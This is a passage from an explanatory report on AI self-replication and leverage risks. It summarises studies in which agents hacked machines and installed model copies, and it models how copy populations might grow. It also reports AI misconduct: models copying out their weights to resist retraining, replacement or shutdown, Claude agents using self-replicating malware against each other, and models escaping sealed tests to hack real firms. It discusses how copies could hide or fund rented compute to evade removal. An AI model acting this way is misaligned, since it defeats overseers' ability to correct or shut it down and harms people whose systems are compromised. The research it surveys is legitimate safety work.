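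Most of the failed runs at later hops failed after the agents had taken control of the target, when they had to hand over to a second agent that did the copying, transfer the weights and start the model. The agents took control in 64% of runs at the first hop, 94% at the second and 96% at the third, so the falling rates are not good evidence that the copies got worse. The targets also differed from hop to hop, which makes the rates at the three hops hard to compare.

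In a separate test, the researchers rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started Qwen3.6-27B once, on the Canadian machine, and did not intervene again. It broke into the American machine, installed a copy of itself there and started it. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the Finnish copy did the same to the Indian one. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each on average. This one completed chain shows that the whole sequence can work on ordinary rented machines, but not how often it would succeed.

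Each agent in the chain could find its next target because the researchers had set up every machine so that the next one appeared under the same name. A real worm would have to search for GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable. Air and colleagues think this is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they did not test it. Their targets also lacked web application firewalls, limits on repeated requests and intrusion detection, and stored login details where real applications rarely keep them.

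Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, made the same point in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. O'Reilly compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected the results to look much less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring, but still thought the research valuable.

Another objection is that powerful models are too large to copy easily. Watkins, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, argued that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small computer worm, and that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos needs too many resources to replicate feasibly at present. Experts in the same article expected that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would attract attention.

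Even large models can be copied fairly quickly. At one gigabit per second, 119 gigabytes takes about 16 minutes to transfer, and Air and colleagues report that a whole replication took 30 to 60 minutes. They compare this with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion, according to the security firm Mandiant. They also point out that large model transfers are routine where people work on AI. A transfer of this size would look strange on an ordinary office network, but few of those networks have the GPUs to run the model. Size is a greater obstacle for the largest models, which need many GPUs working together. A worm that uses a small model, or that does not put a model on every machine, partly avoids this problem.

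### The Toronto worm

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a June 2026 paper by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes a worm that does both. The researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto, built it around an open-weight model that fits on a single GPU. They released it on isolated virtual networks of 33 machines, a mix of Linux and Windows computers and smaller connected devices, in 15 runs of seven days each.

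When the worm takes over a machine with a GPU, it can run the model there. On a weaker machine, it installs a lightweight agent that sends queries to one of the captured GPU machines. The attacker pays nothing for computing, and devices that could never hold a language model can still help the worm spread. But a count of infected machines overstates the number of full copies. The lightweight agents also depend on the GPU machines for all their reasoning, so if defenders found and disconnected those machines, the agents would presumably be of little use until they could reach others.

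On average the worm reached half the network in about five days. Starting from one machine, that is about four doublings, or one every day or so if growth were steady. This is much slower than Code Red or Slammer, because the Toronto worm has to make hundreds of calls to its model for each target to study the machine, then plan and carry out an attack. Guan and colleagues expect the worm to spread faster as hardware and models improve.

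In exchange, the Toronto worm could spread in more ways than Code Red. It looked for whatever weakness each machine had, such as an unpatched flaw or a reused password, and could use newly published flaws within hours of their disclosure. The standard worm models assume a fixed method of spread, so they do not cover this. The worm did not discover unknown flaws, though, so patching and sensible configuration, if both were done thoroughly, would still have protected machines against it.

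The test network was also easy to spread through because it was "flat", meaning that a captured machine could reach all the others. Guan and colleagues call this a worst case. Companies commonly divide their networks into segments, and even basic segmentation would have substantially limited the worm's reach. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately gave the worm no ability to hide, whereas a criminal would try to conceal it. It left consistent traces that monitoring tools could detect. The researchers have not published the code, and they withheld the model's name and parts of the method.

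*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) notes that several earlier studies had dismissed small open-weight models as too weak to pose a significant threat of this kind. Its results make that view hard to maintain. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who was not directly involved in the research, called it a "wake-up call" in an interview with Scientific American and hoped that it would lead people to develop countermeasures quickly.

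### Television boxes and other cheap devices

Both the Palisade and Toronto experiments needed at least some machines with powerful GPUs. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (October 2026) asked whether an AI could copy itself without such machines. They work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous capabilities in AI models. They report three main experiments, each on a different part of the problem.

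The first was about running a capable model on bad hardware. The researchers bought 15 unbranded Android television boxes for about $55 each and split Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B, a 26-billion-parameter model, among them. Each box ran a few layers of the model and passed its results to the next. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (short words or parts of words) per second. According to Wallstreetcn's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report, people set up this cluster by hand.

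In the second experiment, an agent had to prepare unfamiliar hardware to run a model. According to Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), a summary by a security company, the agent was Qwen3.5-9B, and it got another small model, Llama3.1-8B, running on eight of nine types of hardware. Its success rate rose from about 45% to 84% when later agents could use notes from earlier attempts, while advice from the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 made no measurable difference. Copies that pass on what they have learned could therefore get better at spreading even if their weights never change.

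The third experiment combined the steps. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, had to spread a small model through a closed network of eight emulated Android devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials and, according to Wallstreetcn, seven in the other. Other models were less reliable. The devices accepted commands through a debugging connection without a password, so GLM-5.2 did not have to defeat any security. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes the researchers as saying they "don't yet have a full rogue replicator" and notes that they regard these results as an upper bound.

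As in Palisade's tests of Claude and GPT, the model that did the copying installed a different model. GLM-5.2 spread Llama3.1-8B, so it did not have to fit its own much larger weights onto the devices. Gemma ran on the television boxes but did not install itself there. No single model found new devices, moved its own weights to them and ran there well enough to continue spreading.

Such a replicator would also be slow. According to Anthropic's estimates in Red Code, preparing a new device would take 28 to 51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B as the agent and 71 to 150 hours with the Gemma model. At 0.39 tokens per second, the Gemma model would produce only about 100,000 to 210,000 tokens in that time, which a model in a data centre could produce in minutes or hours. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days, and say the replicator would be difficult to shut down because it has no central point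 to switch off.

They also considered a very large network of these devices. Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under criminal control), infected more than two million devices at its peak, many of them cheap television boxes. With 15 boxes to a copy, two million devices could run about 133,000 copies of the Gemma model. The devices' combined computing power would equal that of roughly 40 H100s, Nvidia GPUs that each cost a few dollars an hour to rent. The television boxes would be a terrible source of computing for anyone who can pay for it. They make more sense for an AI that has been cut off from data centres, or for an attacker who values being hard to shut down.

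Zhou and Freeman forecast that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small models may be able to replicate themselves soon after. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic实验显示AI模型具备受控自复制能力，小模型2026年底能力预测引关注* (2026), they fitted a trend to the scores of small open-weight models on ECI, a general index of AI capability, and found a gain of about 13.7 points a year. They then estimated when the trend would reach GLM-5.2's level.

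The method is reasonable for estimating a rough date, but, as Huxiu notes, the index combines results from many benchmarks and does not measure how often a model succeeds at breaking into or setting up devices. A small model with the same score as GLM-5.2 might be better or worse at this job. If the forecast comes true, small models will be able to do what GLM-5.2 did in a network whose devices required no password. Devices that require a password would be a further obstacle.

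Small models can now run on little hardware, but they can be unreliable. In a more modest test at home, Saxton ran a one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on a cheap single-board computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, where it wrote about 13 tokens per second. It passed six of eight checks on following rules and using a tool. In one failure, it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on its list of permitted devices. A replicating agent has to get a long series of such steps right, or at least notice when it has got one wrong.

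### Would an AI try?

In the experiments by Palisade, the Toronto group and Anthropic, people gave the AI the goal of spreading. Other researchers have looked for replication that nobody asked for.

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), Zhang and colleagues in Shanghai gave agents access to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines with software that can start and stop copies of a program. They assigned the agents realistic jobs, like keeping a service running as demand changed. Some scenarios added pressure, such as a threat to terminate the agent. According to a summary by Air and colleagues, over half of the models tried to replicate themselves under operational pressure.

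Starting more copies is a normal way to handle heavy demand on such a cluster, however, and the agents had the access they needed to do it. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how often agents made more copies than the job required. Excess copies can be costly, and it is worrying that a threat of termination can contribute to them, but making them inside a cluster that the operator controls is very different from breaking into someone else's computer.

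Pan and colleagues at Fudan also gave AI systems scenarios that concerned the systems' own survival. The researchers reported cases in which a system copied itself without being explicitly told to, and others in which it planned ways to survive a shutdown command. These are individual cases, and they depend heavily on the set-up. If an agent is given a goal in a prompt and then told that a shutdown is coming, copying itself is a fairly obvious way to keep pursuing the goal. An agent that does this has shown that it can make that connection, but not that it would look for such an opportunity during unrelated work.

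In experiments, the behavior of Claude and other leading models also depended on circumstances. Air and colleagues cite a controlled evaluation by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server when they learned of plans to replace them.

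Conflict with other agents can also lead AI systems to use self-replicating code. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes a 2026 Anthropic experiment in which three instances of the same Claude model had to convert a shared program to another programming language, but had conflicting objectives. The agents used self-replicating malware against one another. Anthropic had designed the experiment to mirror behaviour it had already seen in real use. Claude did not copy itself, but the agents chose a self-copying program as a means to an unrelated end.

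AISI, by contrast, reported in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, despite the large rise in measured ability. The studies suggest that current systems don't consistently try to copy themselves, but that many will when a prompt, a threat or a conflict makes it useful. Air and colleagues worry that this could change as companies train agents to pursue longer-term goals, since an agent with a long task does better if it survives and controls more resources. This prediction is based on theory, and experiments have not yet tested it directly.

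An AI with no inclination to spread could still act as a worm if a person instructed it to. Criminals and states have released self-copying malware for decades. Open-weight models offer them a further advantage because no company can cut off their access. Watkins, in Live Science, considered criminals using AI agents to speed up ordinary cybercrime a more realistic near-term concern than an AI roaming the internet by itself.

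### Outside the laboratory

The closest publicly known incidents to self-copying are escapes from tests. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity evaluations that were supposed to be sealed, and had compromised three real organisations. Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that one model uploaded malware, which 15 systems downloaded and ran before it was removed. Anthropic called this a failure of containment. OpenAI agents also attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face that month.

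The malware in the Anthropic case reached systems that the model was not authorized to access, which no laboratory worm has done. But the 15 systems ran a program that Claude had uploaded, not Claude itself, so they could not have planned further attacks as a copy of the model might. The Toronto worm has never left its virtual network, and Red Code notes that Anthropic's October experiments do not demonstrate an autonomous AI worm in the wild.

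If an AI system were copying itself quickly and carelessly, someone would probably have noticed by now, because it would move large files, occupy GPUs and scan for new targets. A copy running quietly on a rented server, with somebody paying the bill, would be much harder to distinguish from an ordinary customer's model. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore stronger evidence against large outbreaks than against a few isolated copies.

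## How large could a population of AI copies become?

Nobody has watched a population of AI copies grow outside a laboratory, so any estimate of its size has to come from a model. An epidemic model is a reasonable place to start, with machines that can run the AI in place of susceptible people. The reproduction number R is then the average number of working copies that each copy makes before someone shuts it down.

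### How many attempts a copy needs

Suppose that each attempt at copying succeeds with probability p, and that a copy makes n attempts on average before someone removes it. Then

R = p × n

The population grows if R, the average number of successful copies each copy makes before shutdown, is above 1. The number of attempts each copy needs therefore depends on how often an attempt succeeds. In Palisade's tests of copies made by copies, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9% of runs at the second hop and 6% (6 of 94) at the third. At those rates, each copy would need at least 12 and 16 attempts, respectively, before shutdown.

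These rates exclude refusals. Air and colleagues recorded none at the second hop, but at the third the model refused in 327 of 421 runs. If refusals count as failures, the third-hop success rate falls from 6% to 1.4%, and a copy needs 71 attempts. Someone who released a worm deliberately would probably train the model not to refuse, so the 6% rate is more relevant in that case.

A new copy also has to be able to spread. The basic test counted a copy as soon as it answered requests, even if it could not attack anything. In a stricter variant, the agent that did the copying also had to launch the next attack itself. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B did this in 2 of 32 runs, again 6%.

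The number of attempts a copy can make depends on how long each one takes and how long the copy survives. A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes. At an hour per attempt, a copy could make 12 attempts in half a day. If it survived for ten days, the median time companies take to detect an intrusion, it could make 240. R would then be 21.6 at the 9% success rate or 14.4 at 6%.

But the agents in these tests were always given a target. If a copy had to spend a day finding each suitable machine, it would make fewer than ten attempts in ten days. R would then be about 0.9 or 0.6, and the population would die out. A plausible change in search time can therefore move R from far above 1 to below it.

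### Palisade's simulator

Palisade also built a public simulator of what would happen if agents spread as effectively in the real world as in its tests. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the simulator uses the measured replication times and success rates and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. In this scenario, Claude Opus produces 13,000 copies within 12 hours, which is about 13.7 doublings, or one every 53 minutes.

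Palisade's researchers call this an upper limit, since real targets would be harder to find and better defended.

The simulator also seems to make the copies too capable. In the experiments, Opus 4.6 installed Qwen on the machines it broke into, and Qwen is much worse at this task. If every copy instead had Opus 4.6's success rate of 81% and made one attempt every 45 minutes, the population would multiply by 1.81 in each of 16 rounds over 12 hours. Since 1.81^16 is about 13,000, which matches the reported figure, the simulator almost certainly gives every copy Opus 4.6's success rate.

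Suppose instead that the original agent, Opus, succeeds 81% of the time and its copies succeed 19% of the time, as Qwen did at the first hop. After the same 16 rounds, there would be about 65 copies in total, about 13 of them made by Opus itself. If the copies succeeded 9% of the time, the rate at the second hop, the total would be about 27.

This correction may not last as open-weight models catch up. Air and colleagues tested Claude and GPT partly to estimate what those models will be able to do. An open-weight model as skilled as Opus 4.6 and as easy to move as Qwen could pass that skill on to its copies. The simulator's growth rate would then be right for a world full of easy targets, but not for one with ordinary defences.

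In Anthropic's experiment with emulated Android devices, GLM-5.2 made copies from a separate server because the devices could not run it, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). One server that makes copies at a steady rate produces linear growth, while exponential growth requires the copies to make copies too.

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that Anthropic's experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. He is right about self-replication, but Zhou and Freeman claim only that small models may soon be capable of it. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, took their post as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds, according to The Dispute Index. That reading seems fair, since R could stay at zero for a long time and then rise quickly once a small model can do every step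 of replication.

### Adding a ceiling and a removal rate

With unlimited targets, the simulator's growth rate would turn 13,000 copies after 12 hours into 169 million after 24 hours and about 2 trillion after 36. In reality, growth has to stop when the copies run out of machines that they can reach, break into and use to run the model. Let M be the number of such machines and I the number of copies. If each copy makes b new copies an hour while free machines are plentiful, and people remove a fraction γ of the copies each hour, then

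dI/dt = bI(1 − I/M) − γI

At the start, R = b/γ. An owner may delete a copy without fixing the flaw that let it in, so this equation lets copies take over a cleaned machine again, unlike the epidemic model in which people recover and become immune. If R is above 1, the population levels off at M(1 − 1/R).

The number of machines that copies could occupy, M, is hard to estimate. Air and colleagues say that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs, but they expect the number of possible targets to grow as capable models shrink and more organisations install GPUs. As an illustration, at the simulator's growth rate and with no removal, copies would occupy half of the machines after about 14.6 hours if M were 100,000, and after 11.7 hours if M were 10,000. The lower limit would make the final population ten times smaller but would not give defenders significantly more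 time.

Removal affects both speed and size. The table uses M = 100,000, the 9% success rate and one attempt an hour.

| Average time before removal | R | Early doubling time | Copies when growth levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 21.6 | 8 hours | 95,000 |
| 1 day | 2.2 | 14 hours | 54,000 |
| 12 hours | 1.08 | 4.3 days | 7,400 |
| 10 hours | 0.9 | none (shrinks) | 0 |

Cutting the survival time from ten days to one makes the population only about 40% smaller, but cutting it from 12 hours to 10 eliminates the population. Faster removal therefore helps defenders little until R is close to 1, when even a small reduction in survival time has a large effect.

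Defenders do better if they also fix the vulnerability in each machine they clean, because the outbreak then runs out of machines to infect. The outbreak could still be large. If each infected machine initially spreads a copy to 2.2 others on average (R = 2.2), about 84% of the vulnerable machines would have run a copy at some point before the outbreak ended.

A worm can also spread to machines that cannot run its model, as the Toronto worm did, so the number of infected devices can exceed M. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* reports that over seven days the worm spread to an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines in its test network, with chains of infection up to seven generations long. An infected device that cannot run the model, such as a smart thermostat, gives the worm another place to attack from but does not increase its capacity to plan.

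### Where the epidemic model fails

The equation treats b, γ and M as constants. For an AI that adapts, none of them would be.

An agent can choose its targets. It might look for machines with powerful GPUs and weak security, and avoid those that seem closely monitored. Its success rate would then fall as the easy targets ran out, so extrapolating from the first day would overestimate later growth.

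A self-replicating AI can also change its methods, which makes the pool of targets, M, harder to shrink. When everyone patches the flaw that an ordinary worm uses, M falls to zero. The Toronto worm, however, could read published advisories, and it used three flaws that became public only after its model's training ended. Each newly announced flaw could add machines to M until their owners installed the patch. Copies may also be hard to recognise. In Palisade's runs, agents moved the weights with several different tools and set up each new machine differently, so defenders could not rely on finding the same files in the same places.

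AI copies that share notes could get better at spreading as their number grows. In Anthropic's tests on unfamiliar hardware, sharing notes nearly doubled the success rate. If it raised a 9% success rate to 18%, a copy would need six attempts instead of 12 to push R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, above 1. R might therefore rise for a while before targets became scarce. But the copies would need a way to exchange notes, and defenders who found that channel could use it to locate them.

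Copies that hide may spread more slowly but survive longer. The table includes copies that last one day and make an attempt every hour. If they instead made one attempt a day, and this kept them unnoticed for 100 days on average, each would make 100 attempts rather than 24. R would rise from 2.2 to 9, but the early doubling time would lengthen from 14 hours to almost nine days. The population would also be much harder to eliminate. If it did nothing harmful until it was large, it would be a large risk in the Oxford classification, even though the number of copies had grown as a cascade.

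An AI can also rent machines, which no virus can do. Its population is then limited by money rather than by the number of vulnerable computers. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single A100 GPU, which costs $1–2 an hour to rent, so running 1,000 copies would cost $24,000–48,000 a day. Suppose each copy earns $3 an hour and pays $2 in rent, leaving a profit of $24 a day. If a new copy needs $48 before it starts to earn, each existing copy could fund one every two days, or five in ten days (R = 5).

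It is uncertain whether an agent could reliably earn that much. Scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba described an experimental agent that left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission, according to Live Science. But mining usually earns less than it costs to rent a GPU, so it makes more sense on stolen machines. Copies that all sold the same service would also drive down its price. However, providers have little reason to investigate a copy that pays its bills, and some providers rent out GPUs with hardly any identity checks.

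Defenders would also adapt. Machine owners might remove the first few copies one at a time, without knowing they were connected. Once a cloud provider recognised one copy, it could search all its machines and remove hundreds together. Defenders can also use AI agents to find and patch flaws. The Decoder's report on Palisade's work leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from such agents.

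### More copies do not always mean more harm

The number of copies is a poor measure of harm. WannaCry, for example, broke into far more systems after its kill switch had made it harmless than before. An AI copy that runs on a spare server and interacts with no one does little more than use some of its owner's electricity and computing time. A single copy with an administrator's password at a hospital could do far more damage than thousands of copies like that.

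More copies help with some work, such as searching for flaws in many programs at once, sending more fraudulent messages or keeping an operation going after defenders remove part of it. They help much less if the task needs an ability that none of them has. For example, if a model cannot get into a well-defended network, ten thousand copies of it may all fail for the same reason.

Researchers have estimated the damage from worms that people develop with AI, but not from AI that copies itself. Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records. The survey ran in waves between July 2025 and January 2026, each with only 17 to 21 respondents.

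The survey was about "elite exploits" like EternalBlue, which break into widely used software, give the attacker a high level of control and spread without the user doing anything. Respondents compared a world in which AI stopped improving with one in which it let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. By default, the AI model in the second scenario had no safeguards and anyone could download it.

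In that scenario, the median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 was about three times as high. Median expected damage from all such worms was two to five times as high, at tens of billions of dollars a year. Respondents disagreed considerably about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers are. Because there were few respondents and the evidence is patchy, the figures are useful only as orders of magnitude, which is how Halstead and Righetti present them.

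The median expert in the survey expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Both answers came before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which was much better than earlier models at developing exploits, and Halstead and Righetti now consider both forecasts conservative. When they wrote, they did not think AI had met their condition, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was public.

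A worm like the one in the survey would be ordinary code. Its makers would need AI to find the exploit, but the worm itself could run on any vulnerable computer, with or without a GPU. One AI model working for one criminal could therefore contribute to billions of dollars of damage without being copied. The exploit would be the scarce resource, and even a very large AI population without one could do less harm.

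### The dispute over whether replication matters

In 2023, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an AI system's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges in the wild. They thought systems with this ability could have wide-reaching, hard-to-predict consequences. They also warned that placing limits on what else such a system could do might become much harder.

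AI companies have since given replication less weight in their safety policies, even as models have got better at it. Anthropic's policy at first treated autonomous replication as a reason to require stronger safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, the 2024 version made it a checkpoint that did not by itself require them, and the 2026 version removed it from the policy's thresholds. OpenAI moved replication from its list of tracked capabilities to a research category, so it no longer delays a release.

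Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, takes the opposite view. In a comment quoted by Futurism, he warned that the world is rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. If the copies were in many countries, as in Palisade's chain of rented machines, anyone trying to stop them would also have to deal with several legal systems.

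The growth model supports part of this argument. Suppose defenders removed 99.9% of the 54,000 copies in the table's one-day case but left the conditions for spread unchanged. The remaining 54 would recover in about ten doublings, or roughly six days. To succeed, defenders would have to keep R below 1 until the last copy is gone, by fixing flaws, controlling access to GPUs or finding copies sooner. Hacker networks have been hard to eliminate for similar reasons, and the task would be harder still if independent groups of copies used different methods and hosts.

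Sceptics reply that the copies could survive without becoming powerful. Even if the simulator's 13,000 copies all ran Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which needs two H100 GPUs, they would use 26,000 of them. That would be an enormous theft, but leading AI companies have far more computing power and can use it openly. The companies' models would keep improving, and the copies would fall behind unless they could improve themselves with much less compute. Copies that did more work to catch up would have to break into more machines or spend more money, which would make them easier to find.

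The sceptics also point out that the copies would still have to do something harmful. Setting up a model on a rented server takes moderate engineering skill, but causing a global catastrophe would probably require much greater abilities or access to something important. An AI with such abilities or access might not need to replicate, since it could do harm through the access its developer or customers had given it.

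One reply is that the ability to replicate may be a useful warning sign even if replication is not the main danger. An AI that cannot find a machine, install itself and avoid removal is unlikely to be able to run a long campaign against people while operating outside its developer's systems. Another is that uncontrolled copies would be a serious problem if governments decided to slow AI development, because the copies would not have to comply. Sceptics answer that a world able to agree on a slowdown could probably also cut off most of the copies' computing power, though small groups of rented or hidden GPUs would be harder to cut off than large clusters.

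On present evidence, the sceptics have the better case about size, since it is difficult to see how current models could build a population with resources rivalling an AI company's. They are less convincing if they conclude that the copies would be easy to get rid of. A few hundred copies of today's open models, spread over several countries, might be a costly nuisance for years. Any greater harm would depend mainly on what they could break into and what they could do there.

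## How can access to one organisation or network multiply harm?

Access can matter more than the number of copies because organisations and networks turn one decision into many actions. A chief executive's instruction can reach every employee, and a software company's update can reach every customer.

### Influence, then multiplication

With institutional leverage, an agent first gains influence over an organisation or system, whose structure then multiplies the effects of whatever the agent does.

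Companies often give agents influence from the start by letting them send email, change code and spend money, because an agent that cannot act is not very useful. An agent can also find credentials, as the PocketOS agent found its access token, or steal them. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, recent models have taken over simulated company networks. An agent could also pay people for work or access. Agents can already handle money, and *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions one that runs a profitable shop inside an office. An agent could also persuade people to help it, or coerce them, for example by threatening to reveal a secret.

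The size of the second stage depends on how the organisation or network is structured. If everyone in a chain of command passes an order to ten people, it reaches 10,000 people at the fourth level down. A trading system can turn one instruction into thousands of orders, and its trades change prices for everybody who owns the same shares. An update channel delivers the same file to all of a software company's customers. A shared supplier, such as a cloud provider, can harm its customers by failing, even if nobody has tampered with their own systems.

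### The flash crash, Knight Capital and CrowdStrike

The flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes, showed how much ordinary software can multiply harm. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points but ended the day 348 points down. The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, focused on an asset manager that had used an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. According to CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-Minis trade, the algorithm aimed to make up 9% of trading volume. Such an algorithm sells faster whenever other people trade more, even if they are only passing contracts back and forth.

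FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives figures for the 13 minutes before the low point. The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts. All "fundamental" sellers, meaning investors who wanted to reduce their holdings rather than trade in and out, together sold about 80,000, while fundamental buyers bought only 50,000. The algorithm therefore sold more than the gap of about 30,000 contracts between the two groups.

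CME Group, which owns the exchange, defended the sale as legitimate and pointed out that it made up less than 5% of selling in the steepest three and a half minutes. The company had an interest in making this argument, but its figure is compatible with the regulators' account. Much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell rapidly and rarely hold much for long, so the sale could be a small share of all trading but a large share of the net selling. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's trading records, found that these traders did not cause the crash and traded much as they had on the previous three days. Other traders bought the unwanted contracts only at far lower prices.

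An automatic safeguard stopped the fall in E-Minis by pausing trading for five seconds. This gave people and programs time to place new orders, and prices began to recover although the algorithm kept selling for several more minutes. By then, a second crisis had begun in individual shares. Some lost almost their entire value while others rose more than a thousandfold (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018, *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*). Exchanges cancelled some of the trades later that day.

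Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a mistake in a software update. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a technician copied new code to seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market, but missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, Knight had also moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete. When the market opened, the eighth server ran Power Peg and kept sending orders for customer requests that were already filled.

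In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, roughly 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by over 10%.

Knight missed several chances to limit the loss. Its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. No automatic control enforced the $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began to run Power Peg too.

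CrowdStrike sells security software to many large organisations. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty configuration file that crashed the Windows computers that loaded it. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says that the program that checked such files approved this one because of a bug. CrowdStrike released new versions of its main software in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but neither precaution applied to this type of file, which the company used to respond quickly to new threats.

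CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, by which time it had affected 8.5 million devices (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%*). Even on the highest estimate, WannaCry disrupted only about two million systems in the hours before its kill switch took effect. A worm has to find and break into each new machine, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had already agreed to receive its files. Less than 1% of Windows computers crashed, but many of those belonged to organisations that run critical services, as Microsoft explained in a post quoted by GeekWire.

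Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. The fix was to start each affected machine in safe mode and delete the file. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days after the outage began. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise planners to make sure that a disaster cannot disable the response to it, and give the example of storing plans for a power cut on computers. The CrowdStrike outage hindered its own repair in this way, because a computer that kept crashing could not reliably download a correction.

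These failures grew in a few large steps, so they resemble leverage risks in the Oxford classification, but they were far from a global catastrophe. One limit was that CrowdStrike's file could go only to CrowdStrike's customers. The harm was also partly reversible, since deleting that file could get an affected computer working again. An attacker who controlled the same channel could have sent a program that wiped disks, as NotPetya did, and deleting one file would not have repaired that damage.

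### Correlated failure

An AI model can also be a shared supplier. If thousands of firms use the same model to write code or approve payments, they all share its flaws. This can lead to correlated failure, where many systems fail together because of a common cause.

Suppose that 1,000 firms use AI agents, and that each agent has a 1% chance of making a serious error on any given day. If the errors are independent, about ten firms will be affected each day, and a day with more than 30 will be extremely rare. Now suppose that all the agents use the same model, and that it makes serious errors only in an unusual situation that affects every firm at once and occurs on 1% of days. The average is still ten errors a day, but they now happen at all 1,000 firms on one day in a hundred. Each firm's own record would look the same in both cases, and help would be scarce on the bad day because every firm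 would need it.

Actual failures would rarely be this closely linked. Firms give a model different instructions, data and permissions, so the same flaw might matter at one firm but not at another. For many firms to fail together, a common trigger also has to reach them at about the same time, such as a market shock, a faulty model update or a malicious text that many agents read.

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) examined this kind of crowding in financial markets. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, they looked for extreme price changes too quick for people to influence. Between 2006 and 2011, they found 18,520 cases in which a share price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. For comparison, they note that a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to realise that her king is in checkmate.

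The statistical pattern of these events changed at durations below about one second. Johnson and colleagues interpreted this as a shift to an "all-machine phase" of the market and proposed a model to explain it. In the model, N traders choose strategies based on the last m price movements, and 2^(m+1) different strategies exist. When there are more strategies than traders, few traders share one, their trades largely cancel out, and the typical price swing σ is at most about √N. Very fast algorithms have time to use only a little information, so m is small and many traders crowd into the same few strategies. If each trader can choose between two strategies, the typical swing is then at least

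σ = (N/√3) × 2^(−(m+1)/2) × √(1 − 2^(−2(m+1)))

With 1,000 traders and m = 3, there are only 16 strategies and σ is at least 144, compared with at most 32 when strategies are plentiful. With 10,000 traders, σ is at least 1,441, compared with at most 100. Crowding therefore matters more as the number of traders grows, because it makes swings increase in proportion to that number rather than to its square root.

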